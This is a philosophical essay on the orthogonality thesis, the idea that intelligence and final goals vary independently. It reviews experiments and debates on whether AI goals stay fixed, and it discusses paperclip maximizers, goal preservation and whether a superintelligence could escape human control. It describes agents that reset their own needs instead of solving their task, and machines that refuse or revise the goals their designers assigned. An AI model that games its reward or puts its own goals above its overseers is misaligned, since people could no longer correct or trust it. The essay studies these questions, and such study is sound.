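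Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows how easily a stored need can no longer reflect what it is supposed to represent. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three artificial needs, to explore, grasp and open things. These needs grew over time, and the agents could relieve them by doing those things. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of the 80 agents with this action learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of the 80 without it.

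The agents with the reset action weren't following the best available strategy. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and Metoyer added up their squares, so the most relief an agent could collect was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Reaching the goal brought an additional reward, and in every layout he checked, some route to the goal gave a total reward above 0.75. The best routes he found used the reset once or twice and then solved the task. The agents failed to learn this, and most kept acting almost at random. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each use of the reset, every agent learned the task.

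An animal can also relieve a drive without meeting the need behind it, for example by taking a drug that suppresses hunger. But it will still starve if it doesn't eat, while nothing happened to Metoyer's agents when they reset their needs. In this sense the enactivists are right that a stored number doesn't give an agent a stake in what happens to it.

However, the line between the two is less sharp than they suggest. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable agent as one whose internal state affects its ability to maintain that state. In their largest simulation, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until its partner fed it. The energy was still a stored number, but it determined what the agent could do next. A robot that had to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts would be even closer to an organism's situation.

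Such a robot would create a problem for the enactivist. If its needs were real enough to count, nothing so far would prevent its builders from also giving it the goal of making paperclips, which would make it a precarious paperclip maximizer. If its needs still didn't count, the enactivist would have to explain how a real stake improves an agent's ability to predict and plan. None of these experiments shows such an advantage. Metoyer found that his artificial needs didn't help agents explore, once he accounted for the rewards those needs gave for useful steps such as picking up the key. That is only weak evidence, since enactivists never expected artificial needs to help.

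The best remaining reply is that a system that made itself would set its own goals, so nobody could just give it one. De Loor and colleagues report that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed two requirements for an enactive AI. It must be able to generate its own identity as a system, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay viable. Researchers have simulated simple self-producing cells since the 1970s, but no one knows how to build a machine that meets these requirements and can also plan. The designers of such a machine might have very little control over the goals it developed.

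People have been shaping the goals of self-producing systems for thousands of years. A border collie maintains its own body and needs to eat, yet breeders have given it such a strong urge to herd that it may try to round up children in a park. Herding didn't have to help the dogs survive in the wild, because breeders chose which ones would have puppies. No breeder has produced a collie that cares only about herding, and perhaps none could. But the example suggests that an agent that needs to stay alive can still have many other goals, including ones that someone else selected.

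## Open-ended intelligence and the claim that minds form their goals as they develop

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that a mind and its values form together, in a process that is already intelligent before anyone has a goal. They call this process open-ended intelligence. They think enactivists assume too much by giving every thinker one value from the start, the need to keep itself going. If general intelligence depends on this process, a designer who fixes a machine's goal in advance may also limit how intelligent the machine can become.

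### What a given goal leaves out

Weinbaum and Veitas mainly criticize a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition starts with an agent, a separate environment, and a goal that determines which situations are good for the agent. Weinbaum and Veitas object that all of these have to come from somewhere, since intelligent agents don't appear ready-made.

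Weinbaum and Veitas also think that an agent with a given goal can't be fully general. A universal goal that covered every possible goal wouldn't solve this, because whatever served some of those goals would hinder others. For example, adding paperclips to a warehouse serves the goal of filling it but hinders the goal of emptying it. An agent therefore needs a particular goal before it can act intelligently in the usual sense, and they argue that arriving at one takes another kind of intelligence. In their view, general intelligence begins with forming or identifying a problem, well before solving it.

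Weinbaum and Veitas are right that the usual definition leaves this out, but that doesn't make it a bad definition. We can define strength as the ability to lift weights without explaining how muscles grow. They themselves describe their concept as complementary to the usual one. It conflicts with the orthogonality thesis only if the process that forms goals must continue for as long as a mind is intelligent.

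### How an agent and its values take shape

Weinbaum and Veitas take the idea of individuation from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process by which an individual forms, along with the surroundings it is distinct from. One of their examples is an argument between two people who have to act together. Each exchange can change what they think, and so what either might say next. If they settle a point, they have a shared position that neither had planned and that will shape their later discussions. Any remaining disagreement could still change the relationship or end it.

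Their general model begins with simple elements that affect one another and have no goals. By chance, some interact more with each other than with the rest. If frequent interactions become even more frequent, a loose cluster turns into a group with a boundary, much as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together. Such groups can become the elements of larger groups.

Weinbaum and Veitas suggest detecting a boundary with a cluster index:

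cluster index = integration within the group ÷ information the group shares with the rest

Suppose three switches, A, B and C, are each on half the time. A and B always match, which makes the integration between them 1 bit. C matches them 75% of the time, so it shares about 0.19 bits of information with the pair. The index for A and B is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3, so they form a distinct group. If C always matched them too, the index would be 1 and A and B would not be a distinct group.

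Values emerge in a similar way, on this account. In a large market, for example, buyers and sellers may at first agree on very different prices for the same product. As news of these deals spreads, the differences shrink, and prices settle at a level that nobody set in advance. A stable value can guide behaviour, and a system that keeps its values stable has an identity. But Weinbaum and Veitas think most identities are fluid. A system can gradually replace its parts and reorganize itself until it is radically different. They therefore reject the enactivist view that preserving one's identity is the basic value.

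*Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) uses child development as its model. According to the psychologist Jean Piaget, babies begin with reflexes and learn to coordinate them. They then repeat actions that make interesting things happen, and later search for objects that are out of sight. By about the age of two, they can imagine a new way to get something before trying it. A baby who doesn't yet search for objects that are out of sight can hardly have the goal of finding a hidden toy, so some goals become available only as abilities develop. Weinbaum and Veitas think that human development follows a predictable sequence and ends largely because of genes, parents and society. They see no reason why other minds would have to stop developing.

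### Goertzel's case against fixed goals

These ideas suggest an argument against the orthogonality thesis. A goal fixed in advance defines the problem an agent has to solve, so an agent that only pursues this goal is a finished problem-solver. A generally intelligent mind keeps redefining the problems it solves, so it cannot keep a fixed final goal. Weinbaum accepts something close to this conclusion. He told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other" and that the orthogonality thesis rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

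Goertzel (2015) develops the argument further in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He allows that almost any goal might be compatible with any level of intelligence in principle, but he doesn't find this very interesting, since the laws of thermodynamics also allow someone's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He cares about which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have. He argues that these minds will start as systems that people build and teach, and that their experiences will change them, so we shouldn't treat them as random picks from all possible minds.

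Goertzel distinguishes development from learning. A child who develops becomes interested in fundamentally different things, as well as getting better at pursuing the same ones. He concludes that an AI built to maximize its original goal no matter what would never develop in this sense.

In his later post *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel proposes two core goals for an open-ended intelligence: individuation, which means remaining a robust and distinct individual, and self-transcendence, which means growing into something its present self couldn't understand. These goals conflict because stability can prevent growth and radical growth can end the individual. Goertzel therefore suggests that such a mind should use paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions. He says that for anyone who is really growing, "Future me is the same as past me" is both true and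 false.

A machine that turned the universe into paperclips would fail at both goals, since it would destroy itself without becoming anything greater. Goertzel says such a machine would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence, but he doesn't say it is impossible. Unlike an atom bomb, a paperclip maximizer could plan better than any human alive. As with Jaeger's definition, refusing to call the machine a general intelligence doesn't refute weak orthogonality.

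Goertzel's proposal also makes it harder to argue that fixed goals prevent growth. He calls the combination of individuation and self-transcendence the core goal of every open-ended intelligence, and he expects its other goals to be mostly subgoals of this one. Such a mind would keep the same final goal through every transformation while its subgoals changed, as a paperclip maximizer would. Goertzel could reply that his core goal is too vague and contradictory to count as fixed, or that only a goal that includes growth allows a mind to grow. The second reply needs evidence that growth can't serve some other goal equally well.

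Goertzel also criticizes agents that judge actions only by their expected reward. Suppose an action gains 10 points in half the cases and loses 10 in the rest. Its expected reward is 0, the same as doing nothing, and Goertzel worries that an agent keeping only this average will miss what it could learn from the two kinds of case. However, a competent reward maximizer has a reason to remember the difference. If it could find out beforehand which kind of case it was in, it would act only in the good ones and average 5 points. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 5 points to find out.

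### Whether goals do change, and whether they must

The claim that minds form their goals as they develop could mean that goals do change during development, that they must change, or that a mind whose goals stay fixed is less capable. Each version needs different evidence and challenges a different reading of the orthogonality thesis.

Children's goals clearly change, but it is less clear that their final goals change because they become more intelligent. A baby who shakes a rattle and later hunts for a hidden toy may want the same thing throughout, such as for something interesting to happen. Puberty is a better example of a change in final goals, because teenagers start to want new things for their own sake, but becoming more intelligent doesn't cause puberty.

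Adults provide some evidence against this claim. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that mature people rarely move to a higher stage of development, and suggest that they may be under less pressure to do so. Yet adults keep learning, and a chemist can become much better at chemistry over 40 years while caring about much the same things.

If AI systems develop as children do, the goals their designers chose may not survive the process. This is compatible with empirical orthogonality, which is only the claim that arbitrary goals are a plausible outcome. Goertzel thinks it is generally infeasible to predict which goals an open-ended intelligence will have after it transforms itself, and a process that unpredictable could produce very strange goals. Development would count against empirical orthogonality only if it favoured some outcomes over others. Goertzel suggests it might, because if the universe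 tends to produce more open-ended intelligences, this tendency would act as an immune system against paperclip maximizers. He gives no evidence that the tendency exists. He also agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones.

The claim that goals must change depends on an ambiguity in the word "problem". A paperclip maximizer would have to take on many problems that its designers never foresaw, as the section on computing costs explained, but it could do so without giving up its final goal. The argument works only if a general intelligence has to remake its final goals along with its other problems. Weinbaum and Veitas build this into their concept of open-ended intelligence, but they don't show that a mind which lacked it would plan badly. (Whether a general intelligence would deliberately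 criticize its own goals is the subject of the next section.)

Even if all goals form through development, some could then stay fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas allow for this when they describe stable identities as special cases that have almost crystallized or are changing very slowly. A paperclip maximizer could be one of these cases, and Armstrong's restricted version of the thesis requires only that possibility.

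The remaining claim, that fixed goals make a mind less capable, is the most serious objection to strong orthogonality and the easiest to test, at least on a small scale.

### A maze that misleads

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley asked whether aiming directly at an objective is always the best way to reach it. They compare some problems to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in. This looks like a step backwards, so a search that rewards only visible progress would never lead to it.

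Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this idea with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the direction of the exit. A small neural network controlled each robot. A program called NEAT evolved these networks by breeding the highest-scoring ones, making random changes and gradually adding connections.

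The researchers ran the program with three ways of scoring a robot. Objective search gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the exit, measured in a straight line. Novelty search gave higher scores to robots that finished far from where other robots had finished, regardless of where the exit was. As a control, a third version assigned scores at random. Every other setting was the same.

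The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, and the only successful route first led the robot well away from the exit. Each run ended when a robot reached the exit or after 250,000 trials. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Maze | Runs of each method | Novelty search | Objective search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
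| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Lehman and Stanley give the result for objective search in the hard maze as four runs out of 40.)

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to find a solution, compared with 56,334 for objective search. In the hard maze, objective search did no better than scoring robots at random. It kept breeding from robots stuck in the dead ends because they were close to the exit. Novelty search soon ran out of new places to finish in the dead ends, so it favoured robots that went elsewhere.

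The same thing happened when Lehman and Stanley evolved two-legged robots to walk. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with objective search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. A robot that starts to swing its legs in a useful rhythm usually falls over at first, so a search that rewards only distance tends to discard it.

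These experiments show that pursuing an objective directly can be a very bad way to achieve it. They don't show that a changing goal is better than a fixed one, because neither search changed its goal. Objective search always rewarded closeness to the exit, and novelty search always rewarded new finishing positions.

The researchers wanted a robot that could reach the exit, and closeness to the exit was also only a rough guide to that. They had a fixed objective, and they chose a measure of novelty that suited it. When they counted robots as different only if the robots finished at different distances from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than objective search. They suggest combining the two, for example by using novelty search to find a rough solution and an objective to improve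 it.

### Exploring as a means

An agent that cares only about the exit can use novelty search too. Suppose it has 250,000 trials and spends the first 75,000 heading straight for the exit. If it has made no progress by then, it can switch to novelty search for the remaining 175,000, about five times as many as novelty search needed on average in the hard maze. It would explore as long as exploring seemed likely to help, and its final goal would stay the same.

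The first section noted that instrumental convergence works well so long as an agent can foresee which inquiries will serve its goal. But an agent can also have reason to explore without predicting particular discoveries, if it has learned that exploration tends to help with problems of a certain kind. A drug company may test thousands of compounds even though it expects nearly all of them to be useless. The same reasoning applies to the hard maze, which looks like a counterexample because no one could tell in advance which strange finishing position would lead to the exit.

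The agent could still misjudge how much to explore. Some of the most useful discoveries come from research that had no obvious use for decades, and an agent that wanted only paperclips might stop funding such research too soon. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake wouldn't stop, but it would also spend effort on novelties that led to nothing useful. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to waste effort this way when they removed two of the maze's outer walls, because a robot could then finish somewhere new just by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search also doesn't tend to improve a solution once it finds one.

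An agent hired to make paperclips would face the same decision about how much to explore, so this difficulty doesn't by itself refute strong orthogonality. A defender of open-ended intelligence can reply that a hired human has an advantage, because people are curious whether or not anyone pays them to be. Testing whether this matters would require comparing two agents that plan equally well, one curious for its own sake and the other only when curiosity serves its goal. Lehman and Stanley's searches couldn't provide this comparison because neither could plan.

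### Open search with a fixed score

A more recent system combines wide exploration with a fixed measure of success. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe a program that improves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and test software. It begins with one agent and keeps an archive of the agents it produces. At each step it selects an agent from the archive, which then rewrites part of its own code to create a new version. The system scores this version on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

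The system favours agents with high scores but also those with few descendants, and it can return to an old agent at any time. This lets it keep stepping stones that a simpler search would throw away. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than the agents they came from.

The agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from reported problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. A version that always built on the latest agent, with no archive to explore, did significantly worse. The scoring method and the underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

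The experiment provides no evidence about whether a mind's goals would change if it developed freely, because the agents couldn't change how the system scored them. But it counts against the claim that a system's goals must change for its abilities to grow. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that people chose the tasks, so the agents showed only the limited, goal-oriented kind of intelligence. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain why the same approach would stop working on broader tasks.

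The result also supports the view that exploration can serve a fixed goal, since removing exploration made the agents do worse on the same fixed score. But this is evidence about a search method, not about an agent's motives. The score was part of the procedure that Zhang and colleagues designed, and no agent in the archive needed to want a high score for its own sake.

They also did not compare their system with one that could revise its own measure of success. That comparison would be hard to make because a system that lost interest in programming might do badly on programming tests while becoming very good at something else. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that measuring open-ended intelligence is an unsolved problem. They suggest that it depends on how well a system's parts are integrated and how many distinct states the system can be in, but they don't say how to combine the two. Neither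 quantity depends on whether the system's goals change. A well-coordinated network of paperclip factories that could respond to events in many different ways might score high on both.

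## Whether general intelligence includes questioning one's own goals

People can deliberately change a goal after concluding that it isn't worth pursuing. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that an AI with general intelligence could do this too. They think this possibility exposes a flaw in the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

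Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. If both are true, an uncontrollable machine could have almost any goal, including one that leads it to kill everyone. Their objection runs as follows:

1. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, only more of it.
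2. A being with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them.
3. The orthogonality thesis is credible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal.
4. So both premises are true only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in one and instrumental intelligence in the other.
5. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between the premises.

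The same mistake occurs in the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark, which uses "light" in two senses. Müller and Cannon accept both premises about AI, each in its own sense of "intelligence", but deny that together they support the conclusion. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

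The argument would be valid if instrumental intelligence were enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible but doubt it would threaten humanity. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but endangers nobody, because its reasoning is limited to the board. A dangerous chess program would have to realize that extra computing power and a secure electricity supply would help it win, as one does in a scenario of Omohundro's. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame.

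Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the order defines his problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think a machine that threatened humanity would have to resemble the general. They ask why a machine that could see that its power supply is relevant to a game of Go would fail to see that some things matter more than Go.

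The general who gives up a battle to help win the war is too weak an example to support the argument, because she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her larger one. A paperclip maximizer could do that too. A better example would be a general who asked whether the war was worth winning. She might be wiser than her colleagues, but it isn't obvious that she would win more wars.

A machine would probably also not need to be able to judge its final goals to escape human control. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that he leaves open which abilities would produce that performance. One reader in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online debate in which Müller and Cannon answered critics, imagined a machine that was superhuman in every field but too busy to think about ethics.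 The reader suggested that it might destroy all life and realize only 30 million years later that Go doesn't matter.

Another reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and would never abandon its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon's paper makes a similar point. That reply is fair if the question is whether a reflective machine would keep its goal. But weak orthogonality uses Bostrom's narrower sense of intelligence, so a superb planner that never questioned its goal would still be an example of weak orthogonality.

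### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but never do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revised goals. They think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

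In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it had after reflecting, since an AI's goal just is what its actions aim at.

Häggström is less sure how often a superintelligence would reflect. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing good ones is part of planning. People seem to question their larger ambitions more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more often. Häggström calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the machine. He expects it to reflect on its final goal sometimes but to change that goal rarely,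 if ever, except in some special situations.

His example is a paperclip maximizer that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and clears all the world's forests, but only a million if it switches and saves them. It understands that switching would save about 40 million square kilometres of forest, but it compares the goals only by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

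A machine devoted to ecosystems could study the same figures and also keep its goal, because 40 million square kilometres of forest is more than none. Each goal does well when judged by its own standard, which explains why both machines would be stable but gives an outsider no reason to think either goal is good.

Häggström calls this tendency goal integrity, and others call it goal preservation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it among the instrumental goals that many different agents would share, with exceptions where other agents respond to what an agent wants. An example of goal preservation is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges it by his current values. He can refuse it while understanding it and thinking it through, and the more accurately he predicts its effects, the more firmly he should refuse.

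A critic could object that a pill is a poor model of reflection, because it changes Gandhi's values without giving him a reason to change them. If someone instead persuaded him that he must kill one attacker to save a thousand people, he might give up his rule against killing. But the argument would persuade him because he already cared about human life. Persuading the paperclip maximizer in the same way would require an argument based on its concern for paperclips.

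Häggström also answers the complaint that defenders of the thesis allow a superintelligent Go player some thoughts and deny it others. Müller and Cannon list robbing a bank to bribe the opponent among the permitted thoughts, and the idea that it is better to keep a promise than to break it among the supposedly forbidden ones. Häggström replies that the machine can consider any of these thoughts without accepting them, just as people can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it.

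If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise isn't better when it doesn't affect the number of wins, and an intelligent machine won't believe that it is. If "better" instead refers to an independent standard, such as the amount of suffering in the world, the machine could agree that killing everyone would be worse and still have no reason to care. This matters for strong orthogonality because the machine doesn't need a blind spot about ethics to keep playing Go.

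Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would feel compelled to obey. He doubts that all of these conditions hold together. Müller and Cannon said in the online debate that they had tried not to assume moral realism, so their argument needs some other reason for the machine to change its goal.

### How an agent could judge its most basic standard

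The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised the same difficulty more directly when he asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that abandoned paperclips for this reason would never have had them as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worth more by that measure.

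Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the general form of this reasoning the finality argument, which he rejects. According to the argument, an agent would need a higher-ranking goal to justify changing its final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher, so the agent will never change it.

No evidence could refute this argument, because whenever an intelligent system abandoned what looked like its final goal, a defender could say that its real final goal must have been something else. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. His reasoning is convincing about what an agent with a stable final goal would do, but it doesn't establish whether real AI systems will have one.

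Still, the answer identifies a problem for anyone who expects reflection to overturn a final goal. Suppose an agent asks whether its most basic standard is a good one. If it uses that same standard to judge, the standard will usually pass, as paperclips did. If it uses some other standard, that one was more basic all along. If it uses no standard, it has no grounds for preferring any answer, so changing its goal would be arbitrary.

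Müller and Cannon admitted in the debate that they have no theory of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything at all. In their paper, they suggest that a defender of orthogonality could rule out reflection on final goals by claiming that no goal is better than any other, but they complain that nobody states or justifies this assumption. However, a defender doesn't need it. One reader in the debate believed in objective moral truths and was willing to suppose that a paperclip maximizer would learn them, but saw no reason why this knowledge would change its behaviour. Müller and Cannon also consider this position, and reply that moral insight without motivation to act on it needs its own defence. That may be true of people, whose moral beliefs are closely tied to their feelings, but it is less clear for a machine that learned ethics to answer exam questions.

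### Agents with several goals

The problem is easier for an agent with several goals, because it can use some of them to judge the others. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the rest. An agent could revise its goals in a similar way, and after enough revisions it might have none of its original goals left. It would always have some standard to judge by, but no single standard would have to last throughout, so the finality argument would not apply.

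Suppose a machine wants both paperclips and forests but has never decided how much each is worth. On Monday it clears a hectare of forest to make 500 paperclips. On Tuesday it refuses to clear a similar hectare for 5,000. On reflection, it can see that it should have done the opposite, which would have produced 4,500 more paperclips for the same loss of forest. Both goals give it a reason to become more consistent.

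But consistency doesn't determine which exchange rate the machine should use. If it decides that a hectare is worth 100 paperclips, it should clear both hectares. If a hectare is worth 1,000, it should clear only Tuesday's, and if it is worth 10,000, it should clear neither. All three policies are consistent. Once the machine applies one exchange rate everywhere, it in effect has a single utility function, and goal preservation gives it a reason to keep that function.

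Several critics in the debate understood human ethics in a similar way. One thought that people weigh some desires against others, and that reasoning can't create a desire from nothing. Häggström similarly suggests that people are flexible about their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want, if they have final goals at all. Totschnig accepts that this explains some changes in people's lives, but he thinks other changes happen because someone has come to a different view of what is valuable.

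An agent can also have goals about its goals. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a machine could want its goals to be ones that it can justify to other people. Such a machine would have a strong reason to question the goal of maximizing paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig's paper, describes a hierarchy in which serving humanity ranks above maximizing paperclips. When the machine judges that the world has enough paperclips, it drops that goal and adopts another. It could replace nearly all its goals in this way while the top one stayed fixed.

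General intelligence is compatible with having unsettled goals and questioning them, since humans do both. We can't tell from humans alone whether it requires this, because we have no other general intelligence to compare with our own. Segerdahl (2022) thinks that philosophers who discuss future AI have an overall goal of projecting the right human self-image onto it, and he asks whether that goal makes sense.

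### Totschnig's case for full autonomy

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it can reach its destination without human guidance, even though someone else chose its purpose. Philosophers often use the word in a stronger sense. For Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the law, and Totschnig uses "full autonomy" for the ability to decide one's own final goal. He argues that a general AI could have this ability.

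His first reason is that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a superintelligence has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it, and must decide whether an object that can never hold paper is still a paperclip. If it decides the object isn't, it has no reason to turn the rest of the universe into such objects.

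Petersen thought a precise technical specification might avoid this problem, but Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. An agent whose theories changed would be like a judge reading an old constitution, who must choose between what its drafters meant and what they would have meant had they known more. This is the problem of translating goals between ontologies again. A machine that reinterpreted its goal in this way could do something its designers never expected without having asked whether the goal was worth pursuing.

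Totschnig's second reason, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only because it serves some value or principle. It would therefore adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

This describes most human goals well. A company makes paperclips because its customers want to hold their papers together, and it should stop if they no longer want to. But then making paperclips is an instrumental goal. If a value gives a goal its force, the agent ultimately cares about the value, and we can ask what gives the value its force. Unless the answers go on forever or in a circle, they must end with something the agent cares about for no further reason. Totschnig hasn't ruled out that this could be paperclips.

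He refers to his earlier work on four possible sources of values: the objective world, reason, an agent's evolution and an agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal in all four cases. The first two depend on the machine discovering values that hold regardless of what it wants. The other two give no obvious reason for the goal to change. A machine that looked to its evolution for values might find that its training had rewarded it for making paperclips, and one that looked to its own will might find that it wanted to make them.

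Dennis makes a different objection, that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. A real machine with an imperfect model of the world could change its own goal without expecting to. It might also make decisions in a way that doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected utility. These are good reasons to doubt that a goal will stay fixed forever. But an unexpected change would be an accident, so it wouldn't be evidence about whether intelligent agents reject goals they have examined.

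Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She thinks many lay people would call a machine fully autonomous if it served humanity by constantly adopting and dropping lesser goals. She adds that designers might be able to give a machine its values, and it could then choose its own goals within the limits they set.

### Where reflection would lead

Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors call the view that intelligence is only a means to an agent's ends the "instrumentality thesis". They point out that we could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could form its own view of an assigned goal and perhaps refuse it. They treat the choice between these conceptions as a choice about values, because it affects whether people try to build subservient machines or ones that can disagree with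 them about final goals.

As with Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, choosing a definition doesn't change what a machine could do. If researchers can choose whether to build a machine that can judge its goals, a machine that can't must also be possible.

Even if every general intelligence could question its goals, we couldn't infer which goals it would have afterwards. One reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Neither has to switch sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than a mistake in logic. Müller and Cannon mention that an adult playing chess with a young child may decide to let the child win, so that they both enjoy the game. Another reader replied that a parent could reflect in the same way and decide to play hard, to teach the child that the world is tough.

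Müller and Cannon assume that the results of reflection wouldn't be random, but results that aren't random could still be terrible. A third reader suggested that reflective machines might all conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse it.

Häggström reports a suggestion from Armstrong that makes the disagreement more precise. It is to picture an agent's final goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and to ask how many places it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only in one place if every intelligent agent would discover and obey the same morality. There could also be a few dozen stopping places, or the goal might never settle. With a few dozen, designers would have less freedom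 than the thesis suggests, but they could still try to give a machine an initial goal near a good one.

Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer "and similar monsters", but also that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control. His argument supports the second conclusion better than the first, because if we can't predict which goals a machine will choose for itself, we can't rule out one as bad for us as maximizing paperclips. Neither Totschnig nor Müller and Cannon have shown that reflection would lead machines with different starting goals towards the same few ends, so they haven't given a strong reason to reject empirical orthogonality.

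## Whether competition and self-modification remove narrow goals

Machines that start with different goals will end up alike only if something pushes their goals in the same direction. The philosopher Nick Land thinks that selection pushes them towards greater intelligence.

### Land's claim that means become ends

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any agent would want survival, resources and intelligence as means to something else. Land thinks these are the only final goals that last. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. Sex is a means of reproduction, for example, but animals want it for its own sake. Intelligence helps with nearly everything, so Land expects it to become the final goal that outlasts the others.

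Many desires probably did begin this way, but the reason evolution turned means into ends may not apply to a good planner. A young squirrel needs an urge to bury nuts because it has never seen a winter. If it could foresee winter, it wouldn't need the urge. Likewise, an agent that can predict how research will lead to paperclips doesn't need to love research.

Land also objects to the story of Gandhi's pill, because Gandhi knows in advance what that pill will do. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill would mean putting some fixed value above thought.

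A paperclip maximizer might well accept an upgrade that could change its goal. Suppose the upgrade would multiply its output by ten, but has a 20% chance of giving it a new goal that leads to no paperclips. Taking the upgrade multiplies its expected output by eight. After ten such upgrades, the chance that it still wants paperclips is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So an agent that judges everything by its present goal can still make choices that will probably replace that goal. This is a weakness in the argument for goal preservation, although it gives no reason to expect that the new goal would be intelligence. A patient agent could also test each upgrade on a copy of itself first, if its rivals gave it time.

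### The selection argument

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which a writer using the name lumpenspace posted on the forum LessWrong, develops Land's view into an argument about competition. Lumpenspace argues that goals that naturally lead to more intelligence, more options and a better model of the world should have a lasting advantage among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in complex environments. The winners would have no particular reason to be kind to people. Lumpenspace also accepts that brilliant paperclip maximizers are possible, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it.

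The argument begins with the claim that intelligence helps an animal in every environment, unlike a claw or a shell, which helps in only one kind. Lumpenspace adds that human goals broadened as people became better at thinking. For example, an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

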